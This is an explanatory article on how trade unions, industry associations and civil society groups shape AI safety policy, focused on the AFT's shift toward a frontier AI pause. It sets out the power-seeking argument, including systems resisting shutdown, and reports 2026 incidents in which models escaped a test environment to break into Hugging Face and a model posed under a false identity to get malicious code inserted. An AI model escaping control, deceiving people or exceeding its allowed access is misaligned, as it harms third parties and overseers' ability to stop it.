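# How unions, industry bodies and civil society take part in AI safety policy advocacy

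## Who besides AI safety specialists takes part in AI safety policy?

AI safety policy consists of laws, technical standards and government programmes that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small field of researchers and advocates first pressed for such rules. Since 2023, trade unions, industry associations, churches, child-safety campaigners, universities and engineering societies have also taken positions, some for the rules and some against. Several of these groups have more power over legislation than the early researchers and advocates do.

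Specialist safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, were founded mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Non-specialist organisations have another main purpose but also take positions on AI risk. A university computer science department may know far more about AI than PauseAI does, and a union may be just as alarmed, but both are non-specialist because their main purpose is something else. AI companies fit neither description well, since they build the technology and also employ many of the people who warn about it. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States and Europe, which limits conclusions about other places.

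### The core safety argument

The core safety argument is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including by escaping human control, and that governments therefore need to set binding limits in advance. People can accept the forecast without accepting the policy.

The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours sets out its forecast step by step in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that can plan and finish long tasks is worth a lot of money. Developers cannot reliably choose which goals a system learns in training. They train a model on huge amounts of data and then reinforce some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result may match their intentions only in situations like those in training. One system trained to win a simple racing game learned to head for a coin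 that had always been on its route. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the system went after it and sometimes lost the race.

Almost any long-term goal then gives a system reason to avoid shutdown, prevent changes to its goal and gain resources, since all three help it reach the goal. A capable enough system could end up taking power from people altogether. The last step in the forecast is that companies may build such systems without adequate safeguards despite knowing the risk.

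Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat this power-seeking argument as holding only under certain assumptions. They also review a second argument, that human-level AI would quickly lead to much stronger AI. *The Problem*, by the specialist safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on both arguments. MIRI's researchers expect AI systems to build better AI systems with little or no human input. They expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to produce superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities across most intellectual tasks.

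The case for limits needs one further premise to show that they must come in advance, and another to show that they must be binding. On the first, MIRI argues that developers normally make AI systems behave by letting them fail and then fixing them, and that this method breaks down with a system able to hide its aims until it can no longer be stopped. Without this premise, ordinary remedies such as lawsuits and recalls might be enough. The usual premise for binding limits is competition, since companies could otherwise simply restrain themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

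Critics dispute every step of the argument. They say that future systems might remain tools without goals of their own, that developers might solve the control problem while making products that work, or that operators might simply unplug a dangerous machine. People who accept the argument disagree widely about the odds. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given 10% within 20 years and more than 50%. These are personal judgements, and no one has a method for checking them.

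The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma": rules made too soon can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The argument supports policies ranging from mild to drastic. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes many of the American ones.

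- **Testing.** Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, lead a process to test and verify models.
- **Audits and incident reporting.** The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would require both. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
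- **Licensing.** Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, asked for it in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as his models. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. They would also have to carry liability insurance.
- **A pause.** The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.
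- **A ban.** The same bill would bar the release of superintelligence. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing it, and as a first step an "off switch": governments would track the relevant chips and confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down if they chose.

The items near the top of that list appeal even to people who reject the forecast. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want tests for hacking ability or prompt reports of breaches, but a ban makes little sense unless one accepts most of the argument. MIRI openly uses this difference to seek broader support. Its researchers hope the off switch will attract more supporters than a ban because it would also help with lesser accidents. Much of what follows depends on whether people who join because of those accidents will also support a ban.

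### What outside organisations bring

Unions have members who can strike. The Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, went on strike in 2023, partly over the studios' use of AI. Specialist safety groups have no comparable power. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, explaining that her group's protests are small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

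Companies in an industry fund trade associations to represent their shared interests. These associations bring money, permanent staff and detailed knowledge of how a rule would work inside a firm. NASSCOM, which represents India's technology companies, was an outside reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues list it under civil society rather than industry, which suggests that people use these labels loosely.

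Civil society groups that take part include rights, consumer, child-safety and faith organisations, along with charities that study technology's effects on the public. They mainly offer legitimacy, because they can speak for people with no stake in the AI industry or the safety field. Some also supply evidence about those people. The latest survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in 2023, as Transformer reported. That figure reflects support for AI rules in general, not views on superintelligence.

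Academics bring expertise and a claim to independence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and whose findings the UN does not review. Scientific bodies often give up some influence to protect their standing. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, makes no policy recommendations. Individual academics are freer to advocate. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, but he also urged the Security Council to support licensing, so he is hard to classify as either a neutral academic or an advocate.

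Standards bodies, such as the international engineering society IEEE, have authority to write rules, which campaigning cannot provide. They publish technical documents that tell companies how to test a product or manage a risk. The European Union gives such documents particular legal force as harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has officially cited a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law it supports. Very few specialist safety groups have the staff or patience for standards work.

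### Where outsiders can act

Several groups shape an AI rule before it takes effect. The first stage is agenda-setting, a contest over which problems legislators take up. Strikes, open letters, polls and accidents all have influence at this stage. Drafting comes next, and people who know the subject have an advantage there because definitions determine whom a law covers. For example, the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to speed up AI research and partly by its ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Changing either threshold could make the bill cover dozens of models or none.

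Groups can influence legislators' votes through their members and through money. In August 2025 a network of campaign committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not. Once an American bill passes, it goes to the president or a governor to sign or veto. A presidential veto stands unless two-thirds of both chambers override it, so a group with an ally in that office can block a bill that a large coalition helped pass. In the EU, the Parliament and the member governments both have to approve a law, and no single official has an equivalent veto.

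Campaigners often follow a law less closely once it has passed, though much of its content may still be undecided. Many laws state a goal and let standards bodies or agencies decide how to meet it. Enforcement depends on regulators' budgets, insiders willing to report violations and who has the right to sue. Two of the bills that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into other people's systems. An agent here means AI software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision.

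Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, further complicates AI policy advocacy in the United States. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can cancel state rules. Because states such as California passed frontier AI laws before Congress did, a federal bill with light duties and broad preemption could leave the country with fewer binding rules than before. Two groups can therefore both say they support federal AI legislation but want opposite things. Preemption also moves advocacy from state capitals to Washington, and an organisation with influence in one may have little in the other.

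### From expert letters to an election issue

In 2023, advocates made the core safety argument mainly through expert letters and invitation-only meetings. Hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a specialist group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. US senators held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios", and the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Transformer calls this approach the "inside game", in which people worried about AI took jobs in companies, ministries and think tanks and argued for caution from there. Its results included President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office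 in 2025, and by the end of that year the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

Some AI safety specialists have turned to the public. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus on safety. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and religious leaders, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, though signing takes little effort. Unions and churches later joined safety researchers in a longer joint statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

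Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a mass movement for AI safety would probably resort to crude slogans and confuse the debate with misguided proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought technical experts underrated the public, but she was unsure whether such different groups could agree on a single goal.

Events in 2026 then shaped the agenda more than any campaign had. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its most advanced models in what it called a highly isolated environment. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They had coordinated through an abandoned internet forum, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. In another case that summer, a British government agency was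 testing an Anthropic model when the model took on a false identity and tried to persuade a person to put malicious code into an open-source system.

Experts disagree about what the Hugging Face breach proved. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete its task. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a more serious view in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The panel's co-chair Bengio said that its three conditions had come together in a real system, not in a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But the panel also blamed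 neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The two readings are closer than they sound. The core safety argument only ever required a machine to pursue an objective by means that nobody had approved, not to rebel. But the argument's hardest claim is about systems that people could not stop, and people did stop these agents.

That same month, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It called for the ability to pause rather than for a pause itself. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In early August the government introduced a security review of advanced models before release, but the review was voluntary and its terms were unclear, according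 to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in a post with more than 172 million views. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help, followed by agreements that would include China. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him within hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and the president as obstacles.

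Trump responded on September 14 in posts that Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reproduced. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance disputed the competition premise, saying that companies that think they are building Frankenstein should stop. Bengio likewise told the Security Council that the companies could slow down if they chose, but he concluded that no one should count on it. The conservative magazine National Review suspected regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public, because Amodei and Altman lead the market and could gain from rules that entrench them.

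The split did not follow party lines exactly. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. The poll asked about both subjects in one question, so it doesn't show how many of those voters feared losing control of AI and how many feared a higher electricity bill. Some politicians have deliberately linked the two. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning mainly against a local data centre, and he also called for a pause in AI development. He and the other new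 members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill they pass will go to Trump for signature.

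## What do trade unions want from AI policy, and what power do they bring?

American trade unions went into the November 2026 elections with their own demands on AI, most of them about work. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, has nearly 1.9 million members, including nurses and public employees. In July, delegates to its convention in Washington adopted a typical list of demands in *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution about AI's effects on democracy, the environment, work, children and inequality.

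The delegates wanted employers to give workers notice and training before bringing in an AI system. They objected to software that monitors, scores and controls staff, and resolved that no AI system should affect hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline or dismissal without union-negotiated protections. They also wanted workers to be free to refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer adopts without consulting them. The delegates backed a "tech tax" on AI profits, large-scale automation and data centres to fund schools, retraining and pensions, among other things.

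Many unions also want warning of layoffs caused by AI. A 2025 bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would partly meet this demand by requiring large employers to report such layoffs to the Department of Labor.

Unions also ask for human oversight, but they usually mean that a person should review decisions about a worker, a pupil or a patient, while safety researchers mean that people should be able to correct or shut down the system itself. A nurse who can overrule a triage program has real authority on her ward, but that authority would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face.

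Sometimes a single demand serves both safety and jobs. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, which represents truck drivers among others, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The driver could take over if the software failed, and would also have a job. Opponents can fairly ask which purpose comes first, and whether the union would drop the demand if driverless cars turned out to crash less often than human drivers.

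### Contracts and strikes

A union contract can restrict an employer's use of AI without new legislation. American labour law generally requires employers to negotiate in good faith with a union before they change pay, hours or working conditions, which are known as mandatory subjects of bargaining. In its 2024 resolution on AI, the AFT committed to asserting that AI's impact in the workplace is a mandatory subject, and to drafting contract clauses for its local branches. A claim about impact is fairly narrow, because an employer may have to negotiate over how a new system affects staff and still be free to decide alone whether to buy it. The 2026 delegates went further and asked for a legal right to bargain over how employers evaluate, buy, adopt and monitor AI.

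Hollywood's unions have the best-known AI clauses. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and the contract that ended the strike lets studios use AI. But studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was AI-generated. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike that year and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. It later backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. In July, delegates of the American Federation of Teachers voted to press for AI protections in labour contracts too, according to Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*.

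These tools have limits. Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union, and New York, home of the AFT's largest local branch, bans strikes by public employees. A strike also puts pressure on an employer to change only what that employer controls. A school district can agree to keep AI out of grading, but it cannot make OpenAI stop training a model. Construction unions have more direct leverage over the AI industry's growth because their members build its data centres. But those projects are also a major source of work for their members, and several of these unions have supported them.

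### Bills and elections

Unions tried to put part of their agenda into California law with the No Robo Bosses Act, which the state's labour federation sponsored and State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone based solely on the output of an automated system, and required them to tell workers in writing that they used such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules were unfocused and would cover even innocuous software.

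Two weeks earlier Newsom had signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. He has close ties to labour, yet he rejected the unions' own bill. The most likely explanation is that the unions' bill would have affected many more companies. SB 53 puts duties on a few very large developers, while the No Robo Bosses Act would have applied to employers of every kind that manage staff with software. A workplace bill can therefore draw far more opponents than a frontier AI bill, even if it requires less of each company.

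McNerney reintroduced the bill in 2026, and the campaign spread beyond California. Newsom was widely expected to run for president in 2028, and unions in states that vote early in the presidential primaries pressed him to protect workers from AI. They have no vote in Sacramento, but losing their members' goodwill could hurt him in the primaries. This kind of pressure works on politicians who will need union support later. It gives unions little influence over Trump, who can't run again but whose signature any federal bill will need.

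Unions can also help to elect legislators. At its July convention the AFT urged educators to knock on doors for education-focused candidates, monitor polling places and run for office themselves, as Sparks reported. The party it favours won both houses, but AI was only one of the union's causes. Gruenberg (2026), in *Teachers at AFT Convention plan multi-front battle against MAGA*, reported that the same delegates demanded an end to the war with Iran, backed Medicare for All and voted to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE in its present form. AFT lobbyists therefore have many issues besides AI to raise in their limited time with senators.

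The union also campaigns openly against Trump, so it is poorly placed to influence the White House. O'Brien may be better placed. Axios described him as a past supporter of Bernie Sanders who had recently grown closer to the president. But requiring safety drivers in robotaxis is very different from limiting frontier AI.

### The April 2026 letter to Congress

On April 28, 2026, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The groups that led the letter included the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labour, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the country's main union federation. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the service employees' union and the western branch of the Writers Guild. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to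 center workers* (2026) reproduces the text.

It doesn't mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, superintelligence or frontier models. The signatories were worried about what employers do with AI: discrimination, invasion of privacy, surveillance at work and damage to families' livelihoods. They came closest to safety in the specialist sense when they cited a poll in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping existing rules for AI security. They used the poll to show that the public wants regulation, then returned to workers' rights.

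The Economic Policy Institute noted on May 7 that the Future of Life Institute and the charity Oxfam America had signed the letter after it went to Congress. The Future of Life Institute signed even though the labour letter left out its main concern.

Preemption is a plausible reason. The signatories wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". A broad preemption clause could wipe out state rules on both frontier AI and automated management, so a group that cares about only one of these still has a reason to defend the other. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, had already called Trump's order against state AI laws "outrageous and likely illegal" in an AFT statement, and unions sent other letters against preemption. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that also campaign on frontier AI, signed the April letter too, joining labour's position rather than drawing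 labour towards theirs.

### How the teachers' union changed its position

The AFT's position is easier to follow than most because Weingarten has led the union since 2008 and comments on AI often. In September 2023 she attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting with technology executives, researchers and other labour leaders. Afterwards she said in an AFT statement that AI held great promise but raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind". She compared AI regulation to the safety rules that helped airlines grow. She worried about lost jobs, inequity and a repeat of social media's harm to children, and added, "We're not Luddites." When Senator Chuck Schumer produced a bipartisan framework from the forums, she welcomed its attention to deepfakes and workers' rights.

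Over the next two years the union mainly wanted to be included. Its 2024 resolution called for a union "seat at the table" as governments wrote AI rules. In July 2025 Weingarten extended the idea to AI companies, telling members, "If we want it to be better, we have to engage" (Education Week, 2025). That month the AFT launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher training centre that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund. In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York branch leaders objected that the union had set it up with little input from ordinary members.

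Her tone was sharper by spring 2026. In April she joined Sanders and fellow labour leaders on Capitol Hill where, according to the AFT, she called AI perhaps the most fundamental change in history. On May 27 she announced a ten-point plan for schools. She wanted no screens up to second grade, except for children who need them, and an immediate end to AI tools for elementary school pupils. She also wanted to keep companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, away from under-16s. The plan included the tech tax and research free of industry money.

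Jones and Beam's *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (2026) presented the speech as a change of direction less than a year after the academy deal. The change was partial, because the academy carried on and Weingarten was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire", according to AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*. The union kept working with the companies but wanted tighter terms from them.

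None of this was about losing control of AI. In July the delegates adopted the May plan and added the demands on work. The closest they came to the core safety argument was a line supporting "human accountability in the development and use of artificial intelligence". They also opposed the unrestricted use of AI in warfare, but did not ask for a pause or for limits on the capabilities of frontier models.

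Weingarten's own position then changed quickly. On September 15, three days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and the scheduled speakers included AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Five days later Weingarten published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating or extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. In its milder summary of the column, the union asked officials to make safety as important as innovation.

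The Future of Life Institute may have brought this about, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and by mid-September company employees and executives were warning the public. When Weingarten later explained her position, she relied on warnings from scientists and people inside the companies.

### The December call for a pause

On December 1, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until there were enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

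Both demands, and her reasons for them, come from the core safety argument. She says limits must come in advance because AI may cross "thresholds from which we may not be able to return", and must be binding because competition drives the race and voluntary assurances are not enough. Her argument for the forecast itself is weaker, because she doesn't explain why an AI system would pursue its own goals or resist correction. She largely takes the danger on the authority of those who build and study the systems, which is reasonable for a union president but leaves open which systems the pause would cover. A pause on only those models already shown to be dangerous might stop very little, while a pause on every frontier model would stop most of the leading companies' research.

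The text's other claims are about labour and don't depend on superintelligence being possible. Weingarten complains that the AI race is proceeding with too little regard for workers' economic security, and she doesn't want workers or communities to bear the burden of the change. She wants nurses and public employees to keep their professional judgement, and labour to help decide the limits on AI. She also repeats the union's demands on screens and children's data.

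She connects the two sets of claims through the idea of human control. "Humans must remain in control" applies both to the teacher who decides how a class uses a chatbot and to the government that can stop a dangerous model. At one point she separates the two cases, contrasting AI that helps a teacher teach or a nurse care for a patient with autonomous systems that may escape oversight. With that distinction, the AFT can oppose frontier development and still train teachers to use the same companies' products.

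Her second link is the union's experience with contracts. She wants AI developers to make commitments that they can't drop and that outsiders check, and points out that the AFT already demands this of companies that sell AI to schools. In September the AFT had announced an agreement with Microsoft that school districts can add to their own contracts. Microsoft agreed not to track students' use of its AI tools or train models on student and teacher data, with narrow exceptions for safety and security. Districts can pause or end their use of Microsoft's AI after a serious breach.

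Mother Jones' *A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal* (2026) found the enforcement vague. The agreement sets no deadline for fixing a breach and leaves the two sides to work that out in good faith. When the reporter asked what would happen if Microsoft failed to comply, its president, Brad Smith, pointed to the remedies in each district's contract, which he said vary. A deeper problem with the comparison to frontier AI is that a district can stop using the product if it catches Microsoft misusing data, whereas the core safety argument is about systems that people might be unable to stop. A remedy that starts after the breach would do very little against those systems.

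The third and weakest link is money. Weingarten warns that heavy debt and opaque financing have created an AI bubble that is an "existential threat" to members' retirement security. The phrase comes from a letter she sent to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on September 15, the day of the Pro-Human Assembly (AFT, 2026). The word "existential", which referred to a risk to humanity a few paragraphs earlier, here refers to a risk to pensions. The two concerns may conflict. AI companies' valuations depend on the progress investors expect, so a pause on frontier development could burst the bubble she fears.

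Weingarten appears to speak for herself on the pause. She published the text in her personal newsletter as AFT president, and wrote "I am calling" when she demanded a pause but "our union" when she discussed the academy and the school standards. The delegates' July resolution contains no similar demand, and the next convention is not until 2028. Her support therefore does not mean that the union's nearly 1.9 million members want a pause, or that their delegates have voted for one.

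The AFT could soon adopt the pause as union policy. Weingarten tends to announce a position first and get it approved later. The union's executive council endorsed the teachers' academy in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* on July 22, 2025, two weeks after she unveiled it, and the delegates approved her May 2026 plan within two months. The 2024 resolution directs the executive council to review and update the union's AI policy from time to time, so the council could adopt the pause without waiting for a convention. A vote would be a stronger signal to legislators than the essay, because it would commit the union's lobbyists and outlast her presidency.

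### Unions outside the United States

European unions have more of their agenda in law than American unions do, partly because many European countries already oblige employers to inform and consult workers' representatives. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to explain to those representatives how their algorithms work if they affect working conditions or hiring. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it must assess an AI system. American unions usually have to win such rights one contract at a time.

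European unions and employers' federations also signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020, with a chapter on keeping humans in control of AI. Labour was using the phrase six years before Weingarten's essay, but the negotiators had workplace AI in mind, not systems that resist shutdown. The chapter covers safety assessments and clear information for workers when an employer uses AI in hiring, appraisal or dismissal.

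In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, published a complete draft bill in April 2024. Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system and consult staff before using it for important decisions about them. Workers could demand an explanation of such a decision and have a person reconsider it. The bill would also ban some uses of emotion-recognition software and give unions access to data that employers hold about their members. It is far more detailed than the AFT's resolution, and officials could start working from it immediately. Its remedies are those of employment law, such as claims for unfair dismissal, and it contains no rules for developers of frontier models.

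These demands resemble those in the April letter, which suggests that the American unions were not unusual in saying nothing about catastrophic risk. Unions base their AI policy on what happens to members at work, and loss of control over AI has not yet put many members out of work.

### Is job loss an AI safety problem?

Some researchers think the safety field has the wrong priorities and should move closer to the unions' concerns. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty argued in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) that the field concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and neglects AI's effects on people's livelihoods. They expect AI to restructure labour markets in ways that widen inequality. They recommend support for workers through the transition, and collective licensing so that companies pay for the writing and art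 they use to train models.

The unions' case is strongest on how likely the harms are. Employers already use AI to replace and manage people, so the concern doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. If "AI safety" means preventing serious harm from AI, leaving out its effect on how most adults earn a living looks arbitrary.

The usual reply is that job loss and loss of control are different problems with different causes. A perfectly obedient AI system could still put an office full of people out of work. Better control might even speed this up, because employers will hand more jobs to a system they can trust. A dangerous model could also escape from a laboratory before it had replaced any workers. Retraining and a tech tax would not prevent that, and an off switch would not help a translator who has no clients. Economists and unions have studied displacement for decades, but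 few people work on controlling advanced AI. Moving those few to labour policy would probably add little to that field and greatly weaken the work on control.

That reply is stronger for technical research than for policy. Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies respond to ordinary people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of the labour, those institutions would have less reason to listen, and people might no longer be able to correct them. On this view, workers' ability to strike helps keep humans in control, and mass displacement would remove it.

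The argument is speculative, and it depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, not just a large share of it. Even if the argument is right, most of the union agenda would not address the problem it describes. A right to notice before dismissal slows displacement only a little. A pause on frontier development would slow it much more and would also delay systems that people might be unable to stop, so a union could support a pause purely to protect jobs. But a union with only that motive would have little reason to keep supporting the pause if the companies offered its members job guarantees in exchange for dropping it.

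## How do industry associations influence AI safety rules?

Companies that lobby on AI rules usually also fund general business lobbies, technology trade associations and technical forums of AI developers. One company may fund all three, so it can end up paying for positions that its executives publicly reject.

### Who pays and who decides

The US Chamber of Commerce is the country's largest general business lobby. Its members come from every industry, so most of them use AI but don't build it. Companies fund it through dues and donations, and a board of mostly executives oversees it. It reported spending more than $70 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on subjects from tax to trade. Much of its work on AI has little to do with safety. In its *AI Exports Program Comments*, for instance, the Chamber asked the government to align technical standards with trusted partner countries to help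 American AI spread abroad.

Technology trade associations represent a narrower group. TechNet lobbies in Washington and state capitals, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) works in Washington and Brussels. BSA speaks mainly for makers of business software, such as Microsoft. DigitalEurope's members include both companies and national trade associations, so a large firm can have a say both directly and through its national association. Staff at these bodies usually write positions with members, and a large member can often soften a position by objecting. Chamber of Progress, an American group funded by technology companies, says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, though they can still withdraw their funding.

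Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a technical forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. These companies fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the forum's *Our mission*. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. Four of the six directors had job titles in policy or global affairs. The forum publishes technical guidance, runs a channel for sharing information about threats, and manages a $12 million fund for safety research. One of the fund's grants paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

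The forum says it does not lobby, but it responds to government consultations, including one on the White House's AI Action Plan in March 2025 and one on a federal testing standard that September. American law generally doesn't count public comments like these as lobbying, so the forum can influence policy without contradicting that claim.

### How associations lobby

An association often publishes a position paper before legislators have settled on a bill. In March 2023, for example, the US Chamber of Commerce published a report calling for AI regulation. The report forecast that nearly all businesses and government agencies would use AI within 20 years, according to PYMNTS. Supporting regulation in general commits an association to very little, because it can still oppose every specific bill.

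Consultation responses deal with details, so although anyone can submit one, it helps to have lawyers who can write a usable rule. In February 2026 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, asked for views on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a think tank that technology companies help to fund, offered a test the agencies could adopt directly, under which companies could presume that sharing information was lawful if the information was routine, old enough and combined so that it didn't reveal any one firm's plans. Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in startups, told the agencies in April that its own proposal would not burden startups (a16z, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank,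 pointed out in May that some technology companies wanted guidance on collaborations involving AI.

Once a bill exists, lobbyists propose amendments, and companies also do so themselves. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper, which *Time* published the following year, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The EU's final AI Act set separate duties for general-purpose models. Many other companies also pressed for changes, so the paper's own effect is hard to judge.

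Some groups write complete bills that legislators in any state can introduce with few changes. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together state legislators and companies, adopted a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. It would create a state AI office and a programme in which companies could test products under lighter rules. Company leaders sometimes publish outlines for legislation too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of frontier development.

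Associations also warn about costs and lost investment, usually late in the process, when legislators are looking for compromises. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, DigitalEurope and 32 national associations warned that a firm with up to 50 staff could pay more than €300,000 to bring one AI product to market. That estimate was for high-risk products and is little help in judging rules for frontier models, which few small firms develop. It also left out any harm the rules might prevent.

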